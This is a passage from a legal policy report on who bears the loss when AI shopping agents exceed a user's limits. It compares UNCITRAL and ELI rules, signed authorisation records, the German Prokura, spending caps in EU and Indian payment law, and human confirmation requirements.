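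The argument for reliance is therefore strong when the seller had no practical way to discover the limit, and weak when it did.

### Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law

Article 8 follows this distinction closely. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that a party who uses an automated system in its trade-related activities bears the risk of the output. Article 8(1) softens this principle. The other party may not rely on an action if two conditions are met:

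- The party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

A party who may not rely on an order cannot claim that the order created a contract. The rule covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that worked as designed but produced a surprising result. It is an optional default rule and leaves other remedies, such as those under the law of mistake, in place.

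A court judges the first condition objectively, as of the time of the action. The guide mentions the nature of the contract, the type of transaction and past practice between the parties. During the drafting, participants described an unexpected action as one the party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, if it had known in advance. A price of more than twice Ana's limit fits that description.

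The airline might reply that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes, and might point to a warning in the provider's terms. According to the guide, information about how a system works may be relevant, but users may not readily understand it. A court should be slow to accept the airline's reply, because doing so would give the least protection to people whose agents are the least reliable.

The second condition is that the airline knew the purchase was unexpected, or that a reasonable airline in the same situation would have known. Article 8 does not state who has to prove this. If Ana does, she may need evidence from the airline's own systems.

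### Article 22 of the European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation that drafts recommendations for European law, has proposed separate rules for consumers. Its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* cover the design of digital assistants, their supply to consumers, the contracts consumers make using them, and suppliers' liability to third parties. A digital assistant that places orders is an AI agent as this report uses the term.

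The European Law Institute published the rules in May 2025. They have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them. The Institute plans to base model terms on them for consumer and business contracts. Twigg-Flesner (2025), who helped write the rules, recommends them in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* as a template for UK consumer law.

According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The Institute presents this as a safeguard against malfunction and overreach. The Institute's summary mentions no requirement that the trader knew, or should have known, of the departure. If Article 22 has no such requirement, it protects the consumer at an earlier stage than Article 8 does, because the order would not count as Ana's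 at all, whereas under Article 8 it is still hers but the airline may be unable to rely on it.

This differs markedly from the European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022). Under Principle 3, the law attributes an automated decision to the operator, who may not deny it. That principle covers automated decisions in general, so the later rules can be read as an exception for consumers, who rarely control the software they use.

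### Ana's ticket under both tests

In the original example, the limit stays in Ana's settings. In a second version, her agent sends the limit to the airline with the order, and the airline's system sells the €900 ticket anyway.

| Proposed rule | Airline cannot see the limit | Airline receives the limit with the order |
|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL Model Law, Article 8 | Airline may rely on the order, so the ticket probably binds Ana | Airline may not rely on the order |
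| ELI model rules, Article 22 | Order probably does not count as Ana's | Order does not count as Ana's |

The two tests lead to the same result when the limit is visible. Under Article 8, the airline cannot avoid that result by programming its system to ignore the limit, because a reasonable airline that receives such data reads it. The airline might argue that Ana could have raised the limit later in a chat with her agent, which is possible, but an order for more than twice the stated maximum is a clear reason to ask before taking the money.

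If the airline cannot see Ana's limit, she loses under Article 8, because nothing about an ordinary fare suggests that she did not expect it. She could win only on other facts, such as a price so strange that the airline should have suspected a fault. Under Article 22, the result depends on whose expectations count. If Ana's own expectations count, the order is not attributed to her, because a consumer who sets a limit of €400 can reasonably expect her assistant to respect it. The order is attributed to her if the court instead asks what an outsider would expect of someone buying an airline ticket, since €900 is unremarkable. The first reading better suits a rule meant to protect consumers.

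On that reading, the airline has a legitimate complaint. At the Institute's webinar on the rules, the law professor Sophia Tang raised concerns about fairness to traders when digital assistants behave unpredictably. The airline may have turned other passengers away while it held Ana's seat. Ana might also be tempted to use her limit as a free option, keeping the €900 ticket if the fare later rises, but citing the limit to reject it and buy again if the fare falls to €380.

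A short deadline for objecting would reduce that temptation, but it would not reduce the loss on a seat that Ana rejects the night before departure. The supplier could compensate the airline, and participants in the webinar discussed whether suppliers are best placed to avoid such risks. But Tang also thought that some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily. Her two concerns conflict, because any relief for suppliers leaves more of the loss with traders or consumers. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, likewise warned that some of the provisions might go too far and hold back innovation.

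One advantage of Article 22 over Article 8 is that it gives sellers a strong reason to ask for visible limits, because they bear the cost of hidden ones. Under Article 8, a seller may prefer not to receive a limit so that it can plead ignorance. A legislature could correct this by providing that a seller "could reasonably be expected to have known" any limit that a widely used, inexpensive check would have revealed. With that addition, Article 8 is the fairer rule between Ana and the airline, although Ana would still need a claim against her provider when no check was available.

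### Signed authorisation records

At present, the seller usually has no record of the agent's limits to check. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer's records show an order through the user's account, the provider's records show the instruction, and the payment service's records show the charge. All these records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

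The problem comes from how software gets access to accounts. An agent typically presents an access token, which is data that a service accepts as permission to enter. The user may have approved the token weeks earlier, for purchases in general. The retailer can see that the token is valid but can't see the instruction not to buy, which stays with the provider.

Luitel proposes to send the limits along with the order. In Ana's case, this would work as follows:

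1. The provider keeps her original request and translates it into limits that other companies' systems can read. Ana checks and approves the translation.
2. The provider puts her account, the agent and the task into one record and signs it digitally. The signature lets others verify who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it since.
3. Before accepting the order, the airline's system checks the signature and compares the fare with the limit. It rejects the €900 ticket.
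4. The provider, the airline and the payment service store the outcome under the same task reference, so that an investigator can match their records later.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard, does part of this. According to Luitel, its records can show the limits the user approved and the information each participant received. Busch suggests also building consumer protection rules into protocols such as AP2, so that non-compliant transactions would not go through.

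A signed record would give Ana good evidence for the second condition of Article 8, because it could show that the airline had the €400 figure before it sold the ticket. It would also protect the airline. If the provider had mistranslated her request and recorded a limit of €1,000, the airline could use the record to show that it relied on what it received.

The signature does not prove that the limit is what Ana wanted, because in Luitel's design the provider signs, and in agency law an agent's own assurance about its authority is not enough. The record should therefore include proof that Ana approved the translated limits, although she may have changed her mind since. Luitel also notes that AP2 does not determine who bears the loss, how long each company must keep its records or how anyone can retrieve them. Legislation or a contract still has to set the consequences of a failed or missing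 check.

Visible limits can also lead users to pay more. An airline that learns Ana will pay up to €400 has little reason to offer her a seat for €320. The system could instead tell the airline only whether a price is within the limit, and only after the airline has committed to that price. This would make it harder for sellers to discover a user's maximum by trying different prices.

US policy is at an early stage. Luitel describes a Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act of July 2026, which would require some agents to keep real-time records and would direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways of verifying delegated authority. The bill would not expressly require records that connect all the companies in a transaction. NIST's draft concept paper of February 2026 starts with agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

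### A public registry of permissions

A registry would let the seller look up an agent's powers instead of relying on what the agent sends. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose one as part of a much larger reform that would create "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which humans own but AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Each of its acts would need a secure digital certificate, and the law would not treat an act without one as the A-corp's.

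The AI system managing an A-corp could give other AI systems limited permissions under that certificate. The implementation plan includes a registry and "fine-grained public permissions". For example, a public permission might let one system buy economy tickets for up to €400. An airline that checked this permission would know that the system had no authority to place a €900 order, and could hardly claim to have been misled.

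The certificate rule is stricter for sellers than Article 8, since an act without a certificate has no effect even if the seller honestly believed it was valid. That is reasonable only if sellers can check certificates quickly and reliably. The A-corp would also be the buyer, so Ana would not automatically be a party to its contracts. Her own agent would fit the scheme only if she owned an A-corp or the law let an A-corp act for an outside customer.

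*Law at the Speed of AI* makes the narrower proposal that an AI agent be registered before it engages in any material economic conduct, so that every agent is connected to a recognised legal person. Registration would help the airline find out that Ana is behind an order, but not what her limit is. Arbel and colleagues make a similar distinction between certificates, which identify the A-corp and its owners, and permissions, which determine what a particular system may do for the A-corp.

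### The German Prokura

German commercial law gives almost complete protection to outsiders who deal with the holder of a Prokura, a commercial power of attorney that a merchant grants expressly and enters in the commercial register. Section 49 of the Commercial Code fixes its scope. The holder may carry out any kind of transaction involved in running a commercial business, but needs special authority to sell or mortgage land.

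Under section 50 of the German Commercial Code, private restrictions on the scope of a Prokura, a type of commercial power of attorney, do not bind third parties. *Authorised signatory in Germany*, a guide for businesses, explains that this applies to restrictions by type of transaction, place, circumstances or time. A merchant can confine a Prokura to a branch, but must record that restriction in the register.

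Suppose Ana's consultancy gives an employee a Prokura and tells him to spend no more than €400 on any ticket. If he buys one for €900, the firm must pay the airline and settle the matter with him internally. The airline doesn't have to ask about his instructions. German courts make an exception if the seller colludes with the employee against the firm, or if the employee's abuse of the power is obvious.

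The same idea applies to company directors. Under the German statute on limited companies (*§ 37 Restrictions on power of representation*), a restriction on a director's power has no effect on third parties, even where a deal requires the shareholders' consent. If legislators treated AI agents the same way, a private rule that a human must approve large purchases would have no effect on a seller.

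German law also has a less drastic model, the lesser commercial authority under section 54 of the Commercial Code. Trans-Lex's translation, *German Commercial Code*, says this authority may cover a whole business, one kind of transaction or individual transactions. IHK's *Authorizations in Germany*, a chamber of commerce guide, explains that a restriction on the authority does not bind a third party who neither knew nor should have known of the restriction. This is close to the second condition of Article 8. Swiss law also qualifies the protection. In droit-bilingue.ch's text of *The Code of Obligations* (1911), a registered attorney's broad statutory power operates in favour of third parties in good faith.

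Section 54 is the better model for Ana's agent. A merchant who grants a Prokura deliberately gives a trusted person nearly unlimited power and can sue him if he misuses it. Ana is a consumer who gave software permission to buy travel up to a set price. A business could reasonably choose the Prokura rule for its purchasing agent if that persuaded suppliers to deal with it, but the law should not assume that a consumer has made the same choice.

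The Prokura is still a useful guide to designing a registry. *Proxy Directorship, Procuration (Prokura)* notes that a revoked Prokura may continue to have effect while it remains on the register. A permissions registry would need a similar rule. If Ana lowered her limit from €1,000 to €400 but the public entry still showed €1,000, a seller who checked the entry should be able to rely on it, and the provider should be responsible to her for any delay in updating it.

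A seller who sees a Prokura in the register needs to know little else, because the statute defines the authority it gives. With individual permissions, the seller's system has to interpret each user's limits. Legislators could make this easier by defining a few standard scopes, such as travel purchases of up to €250, €500 or €1,000. Ana would then have to choose a public limit either below or above the €400 she wanted.

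## Caps on what an agent may spend

Ana's limits of €400 per purchase and €1,000 a month are both caps. Legislators, payment companies and providers can all impose caps, but they attach different consequences to them and count different things.

### What happens when the agent reaches the cap

Software can enforce a cap by blocking any payment above it. If Ana's card issuer had enforced the €400 cap, it would have declined the airline's €900 charge, and the airline would probably not have issued the disputed ticket. This works best when a company other than the provider runs the check. If only the agent's own software checks the limit, a fault that makes the agent overspend may also disable the check.

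A cap can instead remove the agent's authority to spend above a set amount. A payment over the cap may still go through, and whether the order binds Ana then depends largely on whether the airline could have seen the limit.

The remaining option is to limit what the user has to pay. The ticket stays valid, Ana owes €400, and someone else pays the other €500. Payment law already limits a payer's liability for some unauthorised payments.

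A cap can have one of these effects without the others. If Ana's consultancy buys on invoice, the bank has no card payment to block, and the agent can commit the firm to any amount. Even when the bank refuses a card payment, the seller could still claim the price if its terms treat the order as accepted before payment. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can also stay within a corporate card's limit while exceeding its purchasing authority.

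A statute that merely provides that an agent "may not spend more than €400" would leave open whether overspending must be technically blocked and who bears the loss if it happens. It would be better to require a technical block and specify the consequences if it fails. The block should take priority because it prevents a loss, whereas the other rules only determine who bears it.

### Split purchases

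Caps can count four things:

- A **per-transaction cap** limits the value of a single purchase.
- A **period cap** limits the total value of all purchases in a day, month or other period.
- A **category cap** limits spending on one type of goods or services, or with one type of seller.
- A **count cap** limits the number of purchases in a period, whatever their value.

A single cap leaves gaps. An agent with a limit of €50 per purchase can still spend €2,000 in 40 purchases. The table applies one cap of each kind to three months in which an agent goes wrong.

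| What the agent tries to buy in a month | €50 per purchase | €300 a month | €100 a month on digital goods | 10 purchases a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 grocery orders at €50 each (€2,000) | Allows all | Stops it after 6 | No effect | Stops it after 10 |
| One speaker at €250 | Blocks it | Allows it | No effect | Allows it |
| 60 packs of game credits at €4.50 each (€270) | Allows all | Allows all | Stops it after 22 | Stops it after 10 |

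With all four caps in place, the agent spends €300 on groceries, nothing on the speaker and €45 on game credits. However, a count cap of ten would also stop an agent that correctly orders lunch every working day.

An agent can split a purchase without any fault or bad faith. If Ana asks for a return flight, her agent may find that two single tickets at €390 each are cheaper than a return at €850. Each ticket is within her €400 limit, but the trip costs €780. A rule could add together all orders for the same task. The provider can apply such a rule because it has Ana's instruction. A bank sees only the payee, the amount and the time, so it would need a cruder rule, such as adding together all payments to one seller within 24 hours.

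The cap's period also needs a definition. If the cap resets each calendar month, Ana's agent could spend €1,000 on 31 March and another €1,000 the next day. A rolling 30-day period prevents that.

Period caps are much harder to enforce against sellers than per-transaction caps. Suppose Ana's agent has spent €900 this month on trips she wanted, and then buys a €150 ticket that takes her over her €1,000 monthly cap. The airline cannot know about the other trips. A signed authorisation record could include the remaining allowance, although two simultaneous orders might both rely on the same balance. Banks and providers can keep a running total, so they should enforce period caps. A per-transaction cap can also bind a seller that receives it.

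### Price and total exposure

Suppose Ana's agent signs her up for a €9.99 monthly subscription with a minimum term of 24 months. The first payment is trivial, but she is committed to paying €239.76 in total. A cap that applies only to the price charged today would let the agent do this dozens of times.

The better measure is total exposure, the least the user would have to pay under the contract, including any fee for leaving early. For each date on which she could leave, the provider adds the payments due by then to any fee for leaving, and it uses the lowest total. If Ana could cancel after one month for a fee of €60, her exposure would be €69.99 instead of €239.76.

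If the subscription renews for another 12 months unless Ana cancels, the total rises by €119.88 to €359.64. She can avoid the extra charge only if she knows about the deadline, and the agent may be the only one that has read the terms. The renewal term should therefore count toward the total unless the provider has scheduled a cancellation or a reminder.

Penalties and other conditional charges need separate treatment. A hire car might cost €120 for three days and carry a €1,500 excess, which Ana pays only if she damages the car. Counting the full excess towards a €400 cap would block almost every car hire, but ignoring it would leave out the largest risk in the contract. A second, higher cap for conditional charges would solve this if it covered only sums fixed in the contract. Otherwise the provider would have to guess what damages a court might award for every possible breach.

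An indemnity, a promise to compensate the other side for certain losses, may have no upper limit. Ana's consultancy could accept one in the terms of a free software tool and face claims far larger than its annual turnover. An unlimited indemnity exceeds any spending cap, so an agent should need a person's approval to accept one.

### EU limits on payments without authentication

The EU's payment rules already combine several kinds of limit. They generally require payment providers to use strong customer authentication, which means checking two independent elements, such as a password and possession of a phone. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 lets them skip the check for small payments.

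Under Article 16, an online payment qualifies for the exemption if it is no more than €30 and the payer's online payments since the last check either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Article 11 applies the same test to contactless payments in shops, with limits of €50, €150 and five payments.

The choice between capping total spending and capping the number of purchases matters for an agent that makes very small purchases. If it buys songs at €2 each, the cap on the number of purchases means it must check with Ana after spending about €10, whereas the cap on total spending lets it make about 50 purchases first.

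The EU wrote these exemptions for people making their own payments, not for AI agents. A payer who authenticates can spend more, so the exemptions are not strict caps. But a legislature could copy their structure for agents and block payments where the EU rule requires authentication.

It should be more careful about copying Article 14, which covers a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. The payer authenticates when she sets up the series, and the payment provider may skip the check for later payments. The exemption has no ceiling on the total, so Ana could authenticate once, for €9.99, and pay €239.76 over 24 payments.

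### Indian limits on delegated payments

India's instant payment network, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), lets an account holder delegate payments to someone else. Its operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), introduced this feature, called UPI Circle, in 2024.

According to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024), a delegate who can complete payments alone may spend up to ₹5,000 per transaction and ₹15,000 a month (about $53 and $158 at the September 2026 exchange rate). If the account holder completes each payment with her own PIN, only the higher, ordinary UPI limits apply.

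NPCI wrote those figures for human delegates. In October 2025 it issued circular 201-B, which extended UPI Circle to connected devices and software. *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a summary by the law firm Khaitan & Co, lists the same two limits, which now apply to each device or piece of software. During the first 24 hours after a new delegation, total spending may not exceed ₹5,000. Payments must go to merchants in India.

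The lower first-day limit is a sensible addition that other legislators could adopt. Wrong settings will often show up in an agent's first few purchases, and the limit gives the account holder time to notice them.

The monthly limit of ₹15,000 still allows much higher total spending. An account holder may authorise up to five devices, so five agents could together spend ₹75,000 a month unless the bank applies a further limit. Outlook Money's *BHIM rolls out delegated UPI payments with spending caps and long validity* reports that users of the BHIM payment app can delegate payments to trusted contacts for up to five years. At ₹15,000 a month, that adds up to ₹900,000.

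Circular 201-B comes closest to a cap written for AI agents. Khaitan & Co regard it as a foundation for payments by agents, and its limits apply specifically to payments that devices and software initiate. However, it covers all software, including simple programs, and it is a network operator's rule rather than a statute. It also leaves room for litigation because, according to Bar & Bench's *UPI on Internet of Things*, users may dispute whether a payment exceeded the scope of the delegation or reflected what they wanted.

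### Indian limits on recurring payments

India has separate rules for recurring payments, which its central bank consolidated on 21 April 2026. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), a customer authenticates both the registration of a mandate and the first payment, and can do so in one step. Later payments of up to ₹15,000 need no extra authentication. For insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills, the limit is ₹100,000.

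The Reserve Bank did not write these rules for AI agents, and they contain no overall cap, so a customer who authenticates once can pay ₹15,000 a month, or ₹180,000 a year. But every mandate must have an expiry date, and the card issuer or bank must normally notify the customer at least 24 hours before each payment so that she can opt out of that payment or the whole mandate. Opting out stops payment but does not necessarily release her from a minimum term she has agreed with the seller.

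Paragraph 5(b) would undermine a cap on an agent because it exempts payments under a mandate from any other limits the customer has set. If Ana lived in India and approved a mandate her agent had proposed, her own daily limit would not apply to the payments that followed.

The Reserve Bank proposed broader customer controls in November 2026. According to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026), banks would have to let customers set limits per transaction, per beneficiary and per day for each payment channel, and a daily limit across all channels. The limit per beneficiary would also apply if an agent split a large order into several payments to one seller.

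The draft also includes a "stop switch" that blocks outgoing payments but leaves existing recurring mandates running. A customer who uses it because her agent is out of control would still pay for subscriptions the agent had already set up with her approval. The proposal targets fraud in general, not AI agents, and is open for comment until 14 December 2026.

### Proposals for a cap specific to AI agents

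No legislature appears to have enacted a spending cap specific to AI agents by early December 2026, although a little-noticed bill or regulator's draft could exist. UETA and the UNCITRAL Model Law contain no monetary limits. Luitel mentions no maximum amount in describing the AI AGENT Act, the US Senate bill on agents' records.

The most advanced plan is again in India, where NPCI is developing the Unified Agentic Protocol, a standard that would let AI agents make small UPI payments without approval each time. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that the protocol would build on UPI Circle and on Reserve Pay, a feature that sets aside money in an account for several later payments. Lawrbit's *What's New in UPI* gives the Reserve Pay limit as ₹10,000 for 90 days. Apetrei's sources said that both the amount and the period could change for agents.

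Reserve Pay is an attractive model because the user commits a fixed sum in advance. If she sets aside ₹10,000, the agent cannot draw more than that from the reserve, however many orders it places. But the reserve would not stop the agent from agreeing to a contract that requires further payments from another source.

NPCI had planned to launch the protocol in September 2026 but put it on hold while awaiting clearance from the Reserve Bank. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns about user protection and about liability when agents go wrong. Any agent-specific limits in the protocol are therefore still proposals.

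### Limits in agent products

Some companies already sell payment products with spending caps for AI agents. In May 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood launched a virtual credit card that customers can connect to an agent of their choice. The agent has no access to the customer's main card number, and the customer can delete the virtual card at any time. Robinhood (2026) describes both as safety controls.

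According to Robinhood's help page, *Agentic Credit Card*, customers can approve each purchase in an app, and those who choose not to must set their own monthly limit. A reported preset of $100 a month does not appear on that page, in the launch statement or on the product page, also titled *Agentic Credit Card*, which mentions "hard limits" without giving an amount.

The monthly limit is the only monetary cap the help page describes. In one of Robinhood's examples, a pet owner tells an agent to buy a dog toy for no more than $30. The $30 maximum is in the instruction to the agent, and the card does not enforce it. If the owner has set a monthly limit of $500 and the agent misreads the price, a $300 toy would still be within the limit.

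Robinhood's cap also has only a technical effect. It does not shift any loss to the company, because the help page tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible" for what the agent buys. In the launch statement, though, Robinhood offers to review the instructions and the agent's actions if a payment looks wrong, which could help a customer in a dispute.

For share trading, Robinhood uses a separate account, and the agent can use only the money the customer deposits there. This works well as long as the customer can't lose more than she deposited. The service started with shares only, but Robinhood plans to add options, and it warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. The deposit would not cap the customer's losses from those strategies.

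Fortune (2026) reports that the payment companies Stripe and Ramp, like Robinhood, offer virtual cards for agents. PYMNTS describes products ranging from single-transaction cards to cards with a recurring budget. A single-transaction card allows one purchase up to a set value, so it suits an agent with one thing to buy.

### Whether existing e-commerce limits are enough

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that ordinary e-commerce already restrains agents well. An agent can buy something only by sending data to other companies' systems, which check the buyer's identity and payment method and can refuse the order.

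In the main example, a historian named Marla asks an agent for references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that two sellers' pricing programs have driven up to $24 million. It places the order, but the card company declines the payment because the price exceeds Marla's credit limit.

Desai and Riedl also discuss a more ordinary purchase, a $399 record player. In their example, Marla can ask her bank to alert her to any transaction above $250, and she can contest the payment afterwards through a chargeback, in which the card system reverses it. Desai and Riedl also expect commercial pressure to help, since banks and sellers can turn away an agent that causes too many returns.

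Banks can block purchases by AI agents. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase is blocking purchases by agents that have been given customers' card details. This is much less selective than a cap, because it stops a $4 purchase as well as a $4,000 one.

Credit limits prevent absurd purchases such as the $24 million book, but most users need protection against much smaller ones. A lender bases a credit limit on what the customer can repay, which may be many times what she wants an agent to spend. Such a limit would easily allow Ana's €900 ticket. Desai and Riedl themselves cite a *Washington Post* column about an agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs, which no credit limit and few alerts would catch.

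The other safeguards also have gaps. An alert may arrive after the seller has accepted a non-refundable order. A chargeback suits fraud or undelivered goods, but Ana's airline delivered what her agent ordered. None of these checks accounts for total exposure, so a €9.99 subscription is treated the same as a one-time €9.99 purchase.

Desai and Riedl are more persuasive about limits that users or developers build into the software, such as a maximum for spending on eBay. They think such limits could restrain an agent more reliably than agency law restrains a human, who can disobey and risk the penalty. This is a good argument for technical caps, but it does not settle whether the law should require them. Marla's case suggests it should, because she is the kind of user who forgets to set one.

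### The objection that any fixed sum is arbitrary

A legislator who sets a cap of €400 cannot explain why €390 is safe and €410 is not. The same sum may be a month's food budget for one user and a routine lunch bill for another. In India, NPCI gave software the same ₹5,000 and ₹15,000 limits it had given human delegates a year earlier, although software can place orders far faster than a person can.

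Caps set as fixed sums also become outdated. At 2% inflation, a cap loses about 18% of its value in ten years. The amount people are willing to delegate may change even faster. The Reserve Bank of India allowed recurring card payments of up to ₹2,000 without extra authentication in 2019, then raised the limit to ₹5,000 from 2021 and ₹15,000 in 2022. The limit rose 650% in about three years, far more than prices did.

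The usual way to keep a limit current is to index it to consumer prices. Indexing is predictable and takes little work, but it would have raised the Indian limit only slightly above ₹2,000. If a legislature expects habits and technology to change quickly, it should give a regulator the power to revise the amount and require revisions at fixed intervals.

Setting a separate cap for each sector makes the figures less arbitrary. A €400 cap is generous for groceries but too low for most long-haul flights. India, for example, sets a higher limit for insurance, mutual funds and credit card bills, which is easier to justify because the customer usually has a continuing relationship with the payee. But someone has to classify each purchase, and card systems generally classify the seller rather than the goods, so a cap on gift cards would not work if the agent bought them at a supermarket.

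The best approach is to let users set their own limits and apply a statutory limit only when they haven't. That default might be €100 per purchase and €300 in any 30 days, counted by total exposure. These amounts would still be arbitrary, but an error in them would matter less because any user could correct it. Sellers and programmers would also have a definite number to work with, unlike under a standard such as "a reasonable amount".

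A user's cap works only if it covers every way the agent can spend her money. A provision like paragraph 5(b) of the Indian rules, which exempts recurring payments from the customer's other limits, would defeat the cap.

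## Human confirmation of large or irreversible commitments

A confirmation rule lets the user decide on a purchase that a spending cap would block. If Ana's agent had needed her approval for anything above €400, it would have shown her the €900 ticket and waited. She might have accepted that price for a funeral but not for a holiday. Confirmation can also cover acts that a spending cap would miss because they cost nothing at the time, such as giving up a legal claim.

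### What counts as confirmation

A confirmation is a person's approval of a specific commitment before the agent makes it. A rule that requires confirmation needs to define it exactly, or a provider could comply by relying on a box the user ticked when installing the software.

The approval should come from the user or someone the user has named. In a business, the approver should have authority to make the same commitment, so a trainee who may spend €500 could not approve an order for €5,000. Review by a second AI agent may catch some mistakes, but it should not count as approval because no human has considered the decision.

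The person must see the terms that could change her mind, including the seller, what she is getting, the most she could owe and the cost of backing out. If the agent shows Ana "Lisbon, €900" without saying that the ticket is non-refundable, she approves the price without knowing the risk. The agent should ask for confirmation after the terms are fixed and before it accepts them. An approval given earlier is a setting that tells the agent what it may do in general.

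An approval should cover one transaction and lapse if the terms change. EU payment law already takes this approach in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, under which the code that authenticates an online payment is specific to one amount and one payee, and a change to either invalidates it. Agents need slightly more flexibility because fares can change while a person is deciding. Ana could approve "this flight, up to €920, until 6 p.m." If she set no deadline, a statutory period of, say, 24 hours could apply.

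### Prior approval, objection and reversal

Suppose the agent finds the €900 ticket at 11 p.m., when Ana is asleep. Under a prior-approval rule, it waits for her answer, and the fare may be gone by morning. Under an objection rule, it messages her that it will buy the ticket at 7 a.m. unless she refuses. If she sleeps until eight, the agent will already have bought it. Under a right of reversal, the agent buys the ticket at once, and Ana can cancel it for a fixed period afterwards.

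If the user doesn't reply, the purchase is blocked under the first rule but stands under the other two. An objection period therefore suits purchases the user nearly always wants, such as a weekly grocery order. It is a poor safeguard for a large, unusual purchase, because it protects users only if they read the message in time.

A provider can build prior approval or an objection period into its own software, but a purchase can be reversed only if the seller agrees or the law requires it. For example, US rules require airlines to either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or let the passenger cancel within 24 hours without penalty, if the booking is made at least seven days before departure. Where the airline allows cancellation, an agent could buy such a ticket overnight and ask Ana about it in the morning.

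### Article 6 of the European Law Institute's consumer rules

The European Law Institute's non-binding model rules on digital assistants combine some of these forms. According to the Institute's summary of Article 6, a supplier must offer "either a confirmation or objection model, or allow consumers to opt out entirely". Confirmation and objection are clearly alternatives, so a supplier that offers an objection period doesn't also have to ask for prior approval. It is less clear how the opt-out relates to them.

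The article's grammar makes the opt-out a third option for the supplier, alongside confirmation and objection. An agent that never asks Ana anything would then comply as long as she could switch off its power to make contracts, which would have done little for her on the night of the €900 purchase. On the other reading, the supplier must provide confirmation or objection, and the consumer may opt out of that check if she prefers an agent that acts alone. This reading gives her more protection because only she can remove the check. A legislature that borrows the article should state which reading it intends.

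The summary mentions no minimum value and no special treatment of irreversible acts. A supplier could therefore use the objection model for both a €5 book and a €5,000 holiday. A legislature could keep the choice for ordinary purchases and require prior approval for large or irreversible ones.

Article 6 imposes a duty on the supplier, so breaching it does not by itself cancel the purchase from the airline. Article 22 of the same rules might do so, because it limits attribution to the consumer when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations. A consumer whose agent has always asked before buying can reasonably expect it to ask again.

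Busch, who helped draft the model rules, argues that the law should distinguish an agent whose user confirms every step from one that transacts autonomously. The distinction is useful because much of consumer law can work as it does now when a person sees and approves the offer. But the same product may buy groceries without asking and request confirmation before booking flights, so the law should classify each transaction rather than the product.

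### A traffic light and a list of acts no agent may conclude

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose sorting an agent's acts by risk. Their abstract describes a "traffic light" of staggered task authorisation, which in the contract-law part of the paper mainly shows counterparties what an agent may do. The user chooses a standard grade of authority in advance, and the agent displays it to people as a colour and sends it to other systems as machine-readable data. A limit that the user keeps private affects a counterparty only if the counterparty knew or should have known of it.

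Hacker and Holweg give the example of Air Canada, whose website chatbot gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Under their proposal, the chatbot could have signalled that it had authority to give information and sell ordinary tickets but not to grant rebates. Any promise of a rebate would then have been void.

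Hacker and Holweg do not say what each colour would mean or when a person would have to approve an act. The scheme could use green for acts the agent may do alone, amber for acts that need confirmation and red for acts it may not do at all. Orders by Ana's agent would then be green up to €400 and amber above that. An amber order that reached the airline without proof of her approval would put the airline on notice.

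A separate proposal is a statutory list of transactions that no agent may conclude or that need heightened safeguards. The list could include disposals of core assets, structural changes to a company, and commitments above a standard value that depends on the sector, for instance €1 million. It is meant to prevent catastrophic commitments caused by prompt injection or a system error. Publishing the list would also help counterparties know which transactions an agent cannot conclude, such as the sale of a factory.

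A flat ban is very different from a requirement of heightened safeguards, however. If a company's director reads and approves the final contract for the factory, forbidding the agent to submit it achieves little. The law could instead presume that an agent has no authority for a listed act and let the user rebut this presumption by confirming that specific transaction. A flat ban makes sense only where the law already requires a person to act in a particular way, such as by appearing before a notary.

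Hacker and Holweg suggest that the regime might be optional, in which case the list would not protect a business that had not opted in. Their paper also excludes consumer law. A €1 million threshold would never help Ana, so a list for consumers would have to be based on the type of act.

### Acts that need an express grant

US law on powers of attorney lists acts that require express authorisation. A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another to act for her. Under section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which many states have enacted, general wording such as "all my financial affairs" does not cover the listed acts. They include making a gift, creating or revoking a trust, changing who receives an insurance payout or pension on the principal's death, and delegating the authority to someone else.

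The list covers acts that can give away the principal's property or change who inherits it, often with nothing in return, regardless of the amount involved. The Act applies to human and corporate agents, but a legislature could use the same method for software. Under such a rule, permission to "manage my subscriptions" would not let an AI agent give away Ana's money or hand her account to another agent.

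An express grant of authority protects the principal less than confirmation does, because she gives it once, perhaps years before the act, and then relies on the agent's judgement. She may have good reason to trust a human agent, such as her daughter, in this way. But someone could manipulate an AI agent through a web page, so the law should require both an express grant and her confirmation of each large or irreversible commitment.

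### What makes a commitment irreversible

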